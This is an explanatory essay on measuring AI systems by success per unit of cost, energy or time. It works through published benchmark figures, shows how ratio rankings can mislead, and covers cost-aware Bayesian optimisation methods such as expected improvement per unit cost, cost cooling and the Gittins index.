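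The expert's fee therefore works as a price on failure, which is why the reasoning models rank first. Erol and colleagues confirmed this when they repeated the calculation with Indian wages, which lowered the fee for an AIME problem from $20 to $4.55. The results shifted slightly in favour of cheap models. On AIME, o1, by far the most expensive model per attempt, fell from second place to fourth.

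Even without a fallback, the ratio can favour the stronger system. o3-mini costs between two and three times as much per attempt as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but succeeds almost five times as often, so its cost per success is lower.

Neither version includes the cost of checking answers or the damage from wrong ones. Erol and colleagues say that a user can add both to C, but their own results leave them out. They show how misleading the figure can then be by having Llama-3.1-8B pick random letters on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. Its figure with the fallback fell from $18.58 when it tried to answer to $0.0002 when it guessed, while the best model that tried to answer came to $8.07. A random guess has a one-in-four chance of being right on every question, so no question goes to the expert. But to use the guesses, someone has to be able to tell which one is right, which means already knowing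 the answer. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding such guessers, shuffling the options, requiring several successes in a row or charging for failed attempts.

### Why voting never lowers the cost per success

Erol and colleagues also tested majority voting, which runs a model several times on one problem and keeps the most common answer. With three or four votes, the saving in cost per success was 0% on all six datasets.

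This result follows from arithmetic. Taking k votes costs k times as much as one attempt, so voting improves the ratio only if it multiplies the success rate R by more than k. But a vote can return the right answer only if at least one of the k attempts produced it, and the probability of that is at most k·R. Therefore, apart from sampling noise, no dataset could have shown a gain.

Voting can be worth buying even when it lowers successes per dollar. Suppose A answers yes-or-no questions, all equally hard, and its errors are independent. The majority of three attempts is then right 78.4% of the time instead of 70%, for two cents more, or about 24 cents per extra success. A buyer who would pay 30 cents to avoid an error should use three votes, although successes per dollar fall from 70 to 26. The choice also depends on which resource is scarce. Votes can run in parallel, so three take about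 as long as one, and Erol and colleagues note that voting can be very effective when time is the scarce resource.

Two other methods did lower the cost per success on some datasets. Self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answer, saved 25% on GPQA-Diamond and 7% on the bias questions, but nothing on the other datasets. TALE-EP, in which a model first estimates how many tokens it needs, saved between 0.2% and 67%.

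All of these models are now old, and the dollar figures quickly went out of date. Over the nine months that Erol and colleagues studied, the cost per success with the fallback halved every 2.6 months on competition mathematics and every 7.1 months on AIME. The measure is still used, and *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) describes a team that used it to tune an agent. The limit on voting does not depend on the models.

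### Putting a price on errors

If failures go unnoticed, nobody knows which tasks to retry or to pass to an expert, and the buyer has to put a price on the errors themselves. Zellinger and Thomson do this with a reward for each query:

r = −(C + λ_L·L + λ_E·E + λ_A·A).

C is the cost of running the system and L is the waiting time. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the system declines to answer. The user sets the three prices. The *price of error* λ_E is the most the user would pay to avoid one wrong answer, and λ_L and λ_A are the corresponding prices of latency and abstention. A separate price for abstention is useful because everyone can see when a system has declined to answer, which usually makes abstaining less costly than a wrong answer.

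They applied this to 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark, at June 2025 prices. Three reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) made far fewer errors than GPT-4.1 and two Llama models, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. The reasoning models had the higher average reward once the cost of an error passed a threshold. That threshold is $0.01 in the paper's abstract and conclusion but $0.20 in its results section and graph.

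The higher figure is safer to use, but it is still very low. A wrong answer that only makes someone redo five minutes of work costs $0.20 at a wage of $2.40 an hour.

Including the cost of waiting raises the error cost above which reasoning models are generally better. This threshold is $10 when a minute of delay costs up to $5, equivalent to a wage of $300 an hour. When a minute costs $10, the threshold is $100 in the paper's results section but $10 in its introduction.

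Zellinger and Thomson also tested *cascades*, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a large one if its confidence is low. In principle this can beat both models. If A passed along exactly the questions it failed, and B succeeded on 95% of those, the pair would succeed 98.5% of the time at an average of four cents, less than half the price of B alone. If A's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the cascade would just mix the two systems at random.

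In the experiments, the large model alone generally did better than a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the large model for errors of up to $10,000 because Llama 3.1 405B was unusually good at detecting its own mistakes. That model also graded the answers, which may have biased the results in its favour, although Zellinger and Thomson think the effect was small.

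The hardest step in practice is estimating the price of an error. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and assume that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit and that two-thirds of lawsuits involve a real error. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, then one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, and the expected payout per error is $333. This figure covers only what the doctor's side pays in court and omits the harm to patients who never sue, so the true price is probably much higher.

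They conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors cost so much more than running the model. Their evidence supports this well for questions that cost a few cents each.

### The switching points for A and B

If a buyer gets one attempt per task and nobody notices any failure, B is the better choice once an error costs more than $0.36, the price of each extra success.

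A check that catches some of the failures raises this threshold, because the buyer can retry whatever it rejects. Let u be the share of failures that the check misses, and suppose that it is free and never rejects a correct result. The check then accepts an attempt with probability p + (1 − p)·u. The expected cost is c divided by that number, and the share of accepted results that are wrong is (1 − p)·u divided by it. With independent retries, this gives:

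| Failures that the check misses | Wrong results from A | Wrong results from B | B is better if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 5% | $0.36 |
| 50% | 17.6% | 2.6% | $0.60 |
| 5% | 2.1% | 0.3% | $5 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | never |

With a free check that misses 5% of failures, A delivers fewer errors than an unchecked B and costs a seventh as much. The advantage disappears if the check is expensive, so A is the better choice for software with a thorough automatic test suite, and B is better for letters that a lawyer has to read one by one.

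### Switching points in 2026

The same calculation works for current models. Li and colleagues estimated the cost of running 18 models on Thinkingbox at list prices from September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success, at 12.7 cents, followed by GPT-5.4 at 13.1 cents, while Claude Opus 5 costs 47.5 cents. Their totals imply that moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.4 costs about 20 cents for each extra success, which most companies would surely pay to avoid a wrong refund. Moving from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 5 costs about $20 for each extra success, but this figure is very uncertain because their success rates are so close. A high price doesn't guarantee quality either, since the most expensive model, o3-pro, cost $3.63 per attempt and succeeded only 19% of the time.

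Long tasks are a harder test of the advice to buy the most powerful model. Li and colleagues estimated these costs for the three-hour terminal tasks:

| Model | Cost per task | Tasks solved, of 77 | Cost of each extra solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| hy4 | $3.71 | 15 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $67.60 | 32 | about $290 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $397.16 | 37 | about $5,000 |

The last column compares each model with the one above it. hy4 has by far the lowest cost per solved task, at $19 against $838 for GPT-6 Astra. But it solves fewer than half as many tasks, and a buyer for whom a solved task is worth $1,000 should choose GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is worth choosing only if a solved task is worth about $5,000 or more. Some engineering work is worth that much, but at these prices the running cost is no longer negligible compared with the cost of an error. The thresholds are rough because each model tried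 each task only once and the estimates ignore discounts for text that a model has already processed.

The cost per success in such a table also depends partly on the time limit that the researchers chose. Each model spent between 83% and 99% of its total on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $664 on an unsolved task and $101 on a solved one, and it found 34 of its 36 timed solutions within the first hour. A one-hour limit would have saved much of the money and lost two solutions.

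The cost of an error is easiest to see when an agent handles money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) reports what agents cost to run and how much they waste per $100. Beam 1.0 costs 14 cents per question and wastes $59, while GPT-6.1 Sol costs 29 cents and wastes $25. If waste grows in proportion to the amount at stake, the extra 15 cents is worth spending when more than about 44 cents is at stake per question. Claude Fable 5.2 wastes slightly less, $21, but costs $2.21 per question, and the margins of error are too wide to tell whether it really wastes less than GPT-6.1 Sol. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the most of the eleven agents, at $2.70 per question, and also wastes the most, at $66.

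## Ranking systems by score per unit of cost

A reader who sees only successes per dollar cannot tell whether a system ranks first because it works well or because it is cheap. The reader can usually find out from the separate scores and costs, by comparing the ratio of the highest score to the lowest with the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest. Whichever ratio is larger shows which measure largely determines the ranking.

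The test works because ranking by s/c is the same as ranking by log s − log c, so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the score. The test is exact in two cases. If each cost exceeds the next lower one by a larger factor than the highest score exceeds the lowest, the systems rank from lowest cost to highest, whatever their scores. If each score exceeds the next lower one by a larger factor than the highest cost exceeds the lowest, they rank by score. Most lists fall between these cases. One system with a very high cost can widen the spread of costs without changing how the others rank, so it is worth repeating the test without the extremes.

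When all the systems on a list are good, their success rates can't differ much. If the worst succeeds 60% of the time, the best can succeed at most 1.67 times as often. Costs have no such limit, and on the three-hour terminal tasks GPT-6 Astra cost 107 times as much per task as hy4. As systems improve on a benchmark, a ranking by successes per dollar therefore tends to become a ranking by price.

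### Six agents in order of price

Mehta proposes "cost-normalized accuracy" as part of CLEAR, a framework for judging business agents by cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. This metric is the ratio objective, expressed as successes per $100. The last column shows the all-k success rate for eight runs.

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per task | Successes per $100 | Eight successes in a row |
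|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 260.4 | 72.8% |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 221.6 | 52.1% |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 58.0 | 64.5% |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | 36.8 | 55.7% |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | 25.2 | 58.3% |
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 14.5 | 61.2% |

Mehta's ranking orders the six agents exactly from cheapest to most expensive. The highest cost is 19 times the lowest, while the best success rate is only 8% above the worst. Even the smallest step in cost, from $0.27 to $0.31, is 15%, so the costs alone determine the order, and shuffling the success rates among the agents would not change it.

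Ranking by successes per dollar is a poor guide to consistency. The first-ranked agent has the highest eight-run success rate, but the second-ranked agent has the lowest. Across all six agents, the rank correlation between successes per dollar and eight-run success is 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The plain success rate has a somewhat higher correlation with eight-run success, about 0.5. Without Domain-Tuned, the two correlations become −0.4 and 0.7, so among the other five agents, those with more successes per dollar tend to be less consistent. Six agents are far too few to establish either pattern.

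Mehta's reliability figures also call for caution. Mehta reports that Domain-Tuned succeeds eight times in a row on 72.8% of tasks but only 70.3% of the time on a single run. This is impossible on the same tasks, because a task that passes all eight runs also passes each one of them. The two figures come from different sets of tasks. Each agent ran all 300 tasks once, then a sample of 60 ten times each. A sample of that size has a standard error of about six points, so Domain-Tuned may have drawn easier tasks by chance.

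Other numbers in the paper are harder to reconcile. Mehta puts Domain-Tuned's drop from one run to eight at 10.8%, which implies a single-run rate of about 82%. Weighting the paper's results for each type of work by the number of tasks gives Domain-Tuned 73.4%, ReAct-GPT4 70.5% and Plan-Execute 70.7%. If these are the right figures, Domain-Tuned is cheaper and more accurate than the other two, and the figure of $61 per extra success for moving to Plan-Execute is meaningless. The abstract also reports that agents chosen for accuracy cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as cost-aware ones, but Reflexion costs 4.1, 16.5 and 19 times as much as the three agents that Mehta recommends, and the paper elsewhere attributes the same range to a different company's study. The table illustrates the arithmetic of ratios well but is weak evidence about which agents are reliable.

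Mehta also asked 15 people who lead AI deployments to rate how ready the agents were for use. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with success rates alone, 0.58 with success and cost together, and 0.83 with all five CLEAR dimensions. The experts cared most about reliability, which would explain why adding cost accounted for less than half of the increase from 0.41 to 0.83.

The overall CLEAR score is a weighted sum instead of a ratio. It presumably rescales costs so that the cheapest agent on the list gets 1 and the most expensive gets 0, which makes an agent's score depend on the other agents listed. On this scale, Plan-Execute gets 0.80 and Reflexion gets 0. Adding an agent that cost $50 per task would raise these cost scores to 0.98 and 0.90, shrinking Plan-Execute's lead from 0.80 to 0.08 although neither agent's cost had changed. Successes per dollar lacks this defect because it depends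 only on an agent's own successes and costs.

### Accuracy per watt

Ratios can also rise mainly because systems get better. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million chat messages and reasoning questions to language models small enough to run on the user's own machine. They divided the average success rate by the average power, in watts, that the processor drew. A chat reply counted as a success if a language model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's reply. They compared the best available pairing of model and machine in each of three years. The power figures here are calculated from their success rates and ratios.

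| Year | Model and machine | Success rate | Power | Success rate per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B, NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 293 W | 0.79 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B, NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 271 W | 1.80 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 171 W | 4.18 |

Between 2023 and 2025 the ratio rose 5.3 times. The success rate rose 3.1 times and the power fell by a factor of 1.7, so on a logarithmic scale about two-thirds of the gain came from the higher success rate. Users therefore got much more dependable answers, but readers couldn't tell this from the ratio alone, because a system that still failed on 77% of questions and drew 55 watts would have shown the same 5.3-fold gain.

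On a single machine, ranking models by score per watt can give the same order as ranking them by score. Four Qwen3 models on the M4 Max had success rates from 49.3% to 69.5%, and their published ratios imply that each drew about 353 watts, so accuracy per watt ranked them in order of success.

### Power and energy give different winners

Watts measure how fast a machine uses energy, and joules measure the total energy it uses, which is power multiplied by time. If two processors are equally accurate and draw the same power, they have the same accuracy per watt, even if one takes ten times as long to answer and so uses ten times the energy for each answer.

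Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy per joule improved 18-fold from April 2024 to August 2025. The gain in accuracy per watt covers a different period, so the two figures don't describe the same progress in different units. Better models contributed a factor of about 3 to both gains. Better hardware contributed a factor of 1.7 per watt and 5.9 per joule, and the second is larger because new processors also finish sooner.

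Their results contradict their claim that relative rankings are the same whichever measure one uses. On an NVIDIA B200, a data-centre processor, Qwen3-32B beats Qwen3-8B per watt because it answers more questions correctly at the same power. It loses per joule because each answer takes about 1.8 times the energy, while the success rate is only 1.2 times as high.

The machines can change places too. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the model MiniMax-M2.5 on 80 multi-step computer tasks:

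| Machine | Success rate | Power | Energy per task | Winner on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Max | 37.5% | 295 W | 6.58 kJ | accuracy per watt, by a factor of 3.7 |
| Eight NVIDIA H100s | 39.7% | 1,151 W | 2.30 kJ | accuracy per joule, by a factor of 3.0 |

The same model succeeds about equally often on both systems, so their ranking depends almost entirely on whether accuracy is divided by power or by energy. Accuracy per watt suits a device that would overheat or trip a power limit, while accuracy per joule is more useful to someone who pays the electricity bill.

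The score also depends on how many queries a data-centre processor answers at once. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared single queries with batches of 64. On the B200, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest accuracy per joule of three models with single queries but the highest with batches of 64, although they describe these rankings, too, as stable. For Qwen3-8B, batching cut the energy per query from 6,449 to 548 joules while raising the processor's power from 255 to 883 watts. Dividing accuracy by power would therefore make the batched system look about 3.5 times worse, even though it used less energy per query.

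Their measurements on an iPhone 16 Pro show that when energy use varies more than accuracy, ranking by accuracy per joule can put the least accurate system first. Across five setups, some of which stored the model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, success rates ranged from 28.5% to 42.5%, a factor of 1.5, while energy per question ranged from about 250 to 1,110 joules, a factor of 4.5. The setup with the lowest success rate, IBM's Granite-4.0-h-tiny, had the highest accuracy per joule, and the one with the highest success rate had the lowest. Choosing Granite over the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, which succeeded 38% of the time, would mean giving up a quarter of the correct answers for a lead in accuracy per joule that was within the margin of error.

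Their per-watt figures for the phone are also about a third of what the published accuracy and power imply, so they contain either an error or an unexplained adjustment. The phone's reported advantage over the M4 Max is about 7 times per watt, but the published values give nearly 22. When a table lists both accuracy and power, readers can check the division in a few seconds.

### What "accuracy per dollar" can mean

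People often recommend a system for its accuracy per dollar without calculating the ratio. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, an otherwise careful comparison of systems that diagnose failures in online services. One broken component in such a service can cause errors in many others, and an engineer has to find it. They combined six language models with three simple harnesses, which are programs that feed data to a model and carry out its actions. One harness makes a single call to the model, another lets the model query the data, and the third is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 90 recorded failures, they measured how often each system's first answer named a true cause.

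Their advice names GPT-6 Luna with Codex for when cost matters most and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Codex for when "accuracy per dollar" matters. For a quick answer they recommend GPT-6.1 Sol with the query harness. Their most accurate run used Sol with Codex at a high reasoning effort. Here are the figures for these four, together with the literal ratio:

| Run | Accuracy | Cost per case | Time per case | Correct diagnoses per dollar |
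|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, Codex | 68.9% | 0.9¢ | 69 s | 77 |
| Flash, Codex | 85.6% | 5.5¢ | 574 s | 16 |
| Sol, queries | 85.6% | 8.3¢ | 45 s | 10 |
| Sol, Codex, high effort | 88.9% | 26¢ | 277 s | 3 |

Luna with Codex gives almost five times as many correct diagnoses per dollar as Flash with Codex, the combination Bi and colleagues named as their choice. Flash with Codex ranks fifth on this ratio among the 16 combinations they ran at standard settings. The spread test predicts this, because accuracy varies by a factor of 1.5 across the 16 and cost by a factor of nearly 400, from 0.9 cents to $3.56. The ranking by accuracy per dollar is almost the same as the ranking by price. The four cheapest combinations and the five most expensive hold the same places in both, and none of the others moves by more than two places.

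Bi and colleagues' recommendation is still sensible, because it maximises net value if a correct diagnosis is worth between about 30 cents and $6. A buyer who used the literal ratio would accept a wrong answer in nearly one case out of three to save less than five cents. Above $6, the high-effort run appears better, and ten minutes of an engineer's time would easily cost that much. But the high-effort run solved only three more cases out of 90, which could be chance. Bi and colleagues are really judging that the extra 17 points of accuracy are worth the money and the next three are not, although they call this accuracy per dollar.

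The cheapest run is also much less repeatable. Bi and colleagues ran Luna and Sol three times each with Codex and three times each with the query harness. Luna got about a third of cases right in some passes and wrong in others, compared with 7 or 8% for Sol. Luna was right in all three passes on about half of the cases, and Sol on roughly four-fifths. Luna's accuracy with Codex ranged from 62% to 76% between passes. If its cost stayed the same, even its worst pass would have ranked first on score per unit of cost, so this much variation in accuracy doesn't change the winner.

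Dollars per case also leave out time. Flash with Codex and Sol with queries were equally accurate in the pass that Bi and colleagues used for costs, but Sol took almost nine minutes less and cost 2.8 cents more. If the service is down until the answer arrives, Sol is cheaper overall when an outage costs more than a third of a cent per minute.

Ranking the systems by correct diagnoses per token would give yet another order. On Luna, the single call used about 240,000 tokens per case and made roughly 2.5 correct diagnoses per million tokens, while the query harness used about 388,000 and made roughly 1.8. Per dollar, the query harness was ahead, with 61 correct diagnoses to the single call's 12. It sent much of the same text again with each query, and the provider charges less for text it has already processed, but a token count weights all tokens equally.

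### A floor before the comparison

Before comparing costs, Bi and colleagues excluded every run that was less accurate than NSigma, the best method without a language model. A bare ratio needs this precaution. NSigma looks for the measurements that depart most from their normal range, and its first answer was right in 38.9% of cases. They set this minimum accuracy before plotting the frontier, so they could not adjust it to favour a particular system.

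Without such a floor, free methods would win on the ratio. Neither NSigma nor a random ranking of the components makes any model calls, and the random ranking was right 5.5% of the time. The floor also removed the cheapest and fastest language-model runs, which used an agent called DecompRCA. In this agent, a program narrows the list to at most 15 candidates and a model then ranks them. The true cause was among the candidates in only 57.8% of cases, so even a perfect model could not have been right more often.

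A floor of 38.9%, the score of the free method NSigma, tests whether a language model is worth using at all. It is too low for a buyer who needs dependable answers, because all 16 combinations clear it and Luna with Codex still has the highest ratio. Luna also stays first when 38.9% is subtracted from every score to count only the improvement over NSigma. If the floor is raised to 80%, Flash with Codex becomes the cheapest run that qualifies. A buyer should therefore base the floor on what the job requires rather than on the score of the best free method.

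### Comparing systems without dividing

A row in a table gives a system's success rate at one cost, but most systems can run at many costs, for example with a longer token limit or more attempts. It is therefore natural to compare systems by their whole curve of score against cost, which can be reduced to a number in several ways.

Most evaluations give every system the same spending limit and report the score it reaches. This is adequate when scores barely change with spending, because almost any reasonable limit then produces the same ranking. When scores keep rising, the ranking depends on the limit. Among the four diagnosis runs in the table, Luna scores highest at a limit of one cent per case, Flash at six cents, and Sol with Codex at 30 cents. A variant raises the limit until further spending adds almost nothing and reports the score there. This measures a system's best performance,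 but it doesn't work for a system that never stops improving, and it ignores how much the last improvement cost.

The opposite approach fixes a score and reports the lowest spending at which each system reaches it. The cheapest run that reaches 60% accuracy is Luna with Codex, and for 80% it is Flash with Codex. This turns the floor into a metric, which is useful for tracking how fast a given ability becomes cheaper. One score is enough to compare two systems if one needs the same fraction of the other's spending at every score. Often, though, the better system also reaches scores that the other cannot reach at any spending, so the weaker system has no finite figure to compare at those scores. Reporting the spending needed at two or three scores at least makes this visible.

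Another option is to convert the cost into units of score and subtract it from the score. If a correct diagnosis is worth V dollars, a run with success probability p and cost c is as good as a free run with success probability p − c/V. This adjusted score is the net value divided by V, so it ranks systems in the same order as net value.

| Run | Accuracy | Adjusted score, V = $1 | Adjusted score, V = $10 |
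|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, Codex | 68.9% | 68% | 69% |
| Flash, Codex | 85.6% | 80% | 85% |
| Sol, queries | 85.6% | 77% | 85% |
| Sol, Codex, high effort | 88.9% | 63% | 86% |

The adjusted score is much easier to interpret than successes per dollar. If a correct diagnosis is worth $1, the high-effort run is worth no more than a free system that is right 63% of the time. Anyone who disagrees with that value can substitute another. For a system with an adjustable budget, the evaluator finds the budget at which p − c/V is highest and reports the score there, so nobody has to pick a limit in advance.

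Evaluators can put a price on a score by using what a person would charge to reach it. If a person would charge $40 to reach the same score as an agent that costs $5, the agent saves $35 on that task. Where agents do well on small budgets and people do better on large ones, another informative measure is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. This measure stops being informative once an agent is better at every budget, but the ratio of their costs at a fixed score still works.

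All of these measures depend on how the curve was measured. An agent told it has an hour may plan differently from one told it has a week, so its score one hour into a week-long run can be lower than its score in a separate one-hour run. A budget that the system can divide freely among tasks is also more generous than a fixed limit per task with the same average, because the system can use what is left over from easy tasks on hard ones.

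### Costs on leaderboards

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that leaderboards should show costs. One can keep raising accuracy by calling a model repeatedly and taking a vote or retrying until a check passes. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy therefore rewards developers for spending more, even when the underlying method is no better. According to Mehta, the paper found simple baselines that outperformed complex agents at a fiftieth of the cost.

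They argue for controlling cost, which does not require dividing by it. A fixed budget controls cost, and so does a chart with cost on one axis and accuracy on the other. After reviewing 12 agent benchmarks, Mehta still complained in 2025 that no major benchmark reported costs. Several benchmarks from 2026 do report them, including Thinkingbox, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* and *Agent Money Benchmark*. Bi and colleagues plot accuracy against money and against time, and mark the Pareto frontier on each chart.

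Separate columns for score and cost let a buyer choose a system other than the one with the best ratio, but readers with different contracts also need enough detail to recalculate the costs. The diagnosis study, for instance, used list prices for runs made through a subscription.

The score must also come from the task whose cost is being measured. Bi and colleagues list each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability, where MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 45.1. But with Codex, MiMo diagnosed 74.4% of the failures correctly, partly because it left some cases unfinished, while Flash diagnosed 85.6%. A buyer who divided the general index by the cost of diagnosing a failure would get a ratio that looks precise but whose numerator is a poor measure of how well the model diagnoses failures.

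## Tuning a system and choosing experiments by value per cost

An engineer tuning a system pays for each configuration they try, and pays again every time the chosen one runs. Testing System A on 100 tasks costs $1, and testing System B on them costs $10. Over a million real tasks, A costs $10,000 to run and B costs $100,000.

Dividing by the cost of a trial affects which configurations the engineer tests first, but the engineer can still choose the most reliable of those tested. Dividing by the running cost instead affects which configuration scores highest, so it can select an unreliable system even if the tests were free and perfectly accurate.

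Testing an agent means running it, so agents that are expensive to run are often expensive to test. A search that avoids expensive trials therefore also avoids these agents, and it may use up its budget before it tries the most reliable agent.

### Expected improvement per unit cost

Bayesian optimisation is a way to find a good configuration in few trials. After each trial, it updates a statistical model that estimates the score of every untested configuration and the uncertainty of each estimate. A formula called an acquisition function uses these estimates to assign a value to each possible trial, and the method runs the trial with the highest value.

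The best-known acquisition function is *expected improvement*:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f*)],

where f(x) is the unknown score of configuration x and f* is the best score so far. The zero is there because an engineer who gets a worse result simply keeps the old configuration. Suppose the model predicts that x will match the current best on average, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The expected improvement is then about 0.4σ, so trials with more uncertain results are worth more.

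Some trials cost far more than others. In one tuning problem from the literature, a trial takes from two to ten hours. The usual adjustment is to divide a trial's expected improvement by its cost, which gives *expected improvement per unit cost*, EI(x)/c(x).

### How the rule can fail

Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* that the ratio of the best policy's expected gain to this rule's can be arbitrarily large, depending on the tuning problem.

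Their proof builds such a problem from cheap trials with predictable results and one expensive trial with an unpredictable result. For example, suppose an engineer has $101 to spend on improving a configuration, with 101 minor variants and one redesign to try. On average, each would score the same as the current configuration, and their results are independent.

| | Each minor variant | Redesign |
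|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | $1 | $101 |
| Standard deviation of the result | 0.01 points | 1 point |
| Expected improvement | 0.00399 points | 0.399 points |
| Expected improvement per dollar | 0.00399 | 0.00395 |

The rule picks a minor variant first. This leaves $100, too little for the redesign, so the engineer spends the rest on minor variants too. The best of all 101 will improve the score by about 0.025 points on average, whereas the redesign would have improved it by 0.4 points, 16 times as much. If the variants cost a tenth as much and their effects varied a tenth as much, the engineer could afford 1,010 of them, and the redesign would improve the score by about 120 times as much as the best one.

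The rule goes wrong because it values improvements as if they added up. If they did, the 101 variants would be worth 0.403 points in total and the rule would be right. But the engineer can use only one configuration in the end, so only the best result counts. Astudillo and colleagues contrast this with the knapsack problem, where someone packs items under a weight limit and the values do add up. Packing by value per unit of weight then achieves at least half of the best possible total. (Strictly, the packer also has to compare the result with the single most valuable item that fits.)

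The second half of the theorem shows that ignoring the cost isn't safe either. If the results of the minor variants had a standard deviation of 0.99 points instead of 0.01, plain expected improvement would still choose the redesign, because its standard deviation of 1 point is slightly larger. It would spend all $101 on the redesign for an expected gain of 0.4 points, while testing the 101 variants would have given an expected gain of about 2.5 points.

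These are worst cases. Results on the eight test problems in the same paper were more mixed, with plain expected improvement doing worst on some and the ratio or a variant of it doing worst on others.

Guinet, Perrone and Archambeau (2020), in *Pareto-efficient Acquisition Functions for Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization*, give stronger evidence against the ratio. They tuned XGBoost, a widely used program for making predictions from tabular data, on 144 problems, dividing expected improvement by c^α for various exponents α. With 100 trials per search, the full ratio (α = 1) severely reduced accuracy. An exponent of 0.1 halved the search time with about a 1% loss of accuracy, and 0.01 saved a fifth of the time with no loss. When they limited the time instead of the number of trials, the best exponent was around 0.2. The ratio did poorly even when time was very short, where one would expect it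 to help most.

### Four remedies

**Cost cooling** changes the exponent during the search. It divides expected improvement by c^α, where α is the share of the budget that remains. The search starts with the full ratio and ends with plain expected improvement, so it favours cheap trials early and allows expensive ones later. Guinet and colleagues describe the gains over plain expected improvement as modest, and the method needs a budget fixed in advance. It also fails on the redesign example. The exponent starts at 1, so the first trial is a minor variant. The exponent then falls to 0.99, just low enough for the redesign to score higher, but the remaining budget no longer covers the redesign.

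Guinet and colleagues propose **Pareto-efficient acquisition** as the remedy. It finds the highest expected improvement among the available trials, keeps every trial with at least a chosen fraction of that maximum, and runs the cheapest of these. With the floor at 90% of the maximum, the method handles both halves of the theorem correctly, choosing the redesign when the variants are nearly worthless and a variant when they are nearly as good as the redesign. It can still choose badly between these extremes. If each variant had half the expected improvement of the redesign, the floor would exclude them all, although running 101 of them would yield about three times as much improvement as the redesign. On the 144 problems, the method generally beat both the ratio and plain expected improvement within a fixed time.

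**Planning several steps ahead** deals with the cause of the failure directly. Astudillo and colleagues value a trial by what the engineer can expect to have at the end of a short sequence of trials that starts with it:

1. For each possible first trial, draw several possible results from the statistical model.
2. For each result, update the model, subtract the cost from the budget, and work out the best next trial in the same way.
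3. After two or four steps, or when the money runs out, record how far the best score has risen.
4. Average over the possible results and run the first trial with the highest average.

A small improvement that a later trial would overtake adds nothing to this total. The method compared well with the ratio, cost cooling and plain expected improvement on the eight problems. With four steps, it takes about 40 seconds to seven minutes to choose each trial, while the simpler rules take at most half a minute. The extra time hardly matters when a trial takes hours, but it would if a trial took seconds.

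**The Gittins index** comes from a puzzle that economists call Pandora's Box. There are several closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and a known probability distribution for the reward inside. The player may open any number of boxes but keeps only the best reward. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that this strategy is optimal:

1. For each box, find the reward g at which the expected improvement over g exactly equals the cost of opening the box. This is the box's index.
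2. Open the closed box with the highest index.
3. Stop when the best reward so far is at least as high as every remaining index.

The index is a break-even point, since someone who already holds a reward of g gains nothing on average by opening the box. The cost is subtracted, as in net value, so the player needs an exchange rate between money and score. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the player has to stay within a budget on average, some exchange rate makes the strategy optimal again.

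If $1 counts as 0.001 points in the example, the redesign has an index of 0.90 points and each minor variant has an index of 0.009, so the engineer tries the redesign first. The more variable variants have an index of about 2.7, so the engineer would start with those instead. In the first case, the redesign and the variants have nearly the same ratio, but their indices differ by a factor of 100.

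Xie and colleagues use the index as an acquisition function and recompute it as trial results update the statistical model. The proof of optimality no longer applies, because it assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, whereas a trial reveals something about similar configurations. In their experiments, the index matched or beat the strongest alternatives on most medium-difficulty problems and performed about as well as those alternatives on very easy and very hard ones.

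### Why the ratio is still in use

*Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (Langerak, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the plain ratio, five years after the theorem, to help a designer decide which prototype to build next. For a games joystick, changing a software parameter might cost $10 and printing a new shell $100, while reusing a part from an earlier prototype costs little. The method found designs about as good as a search that ignored cost, for roughly 70% of the money. In a study with 12 participants, the figure was 67%.

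Their reasons are that the ratio needs only a small change to the standard method and that designers can usually estimate the costs in advance. Xie and colleagues add that the ratio is quick to compute, works well on many real problems and is the standard cost-aware choice in BoTorch, a popular library for Bayesian optimisation.

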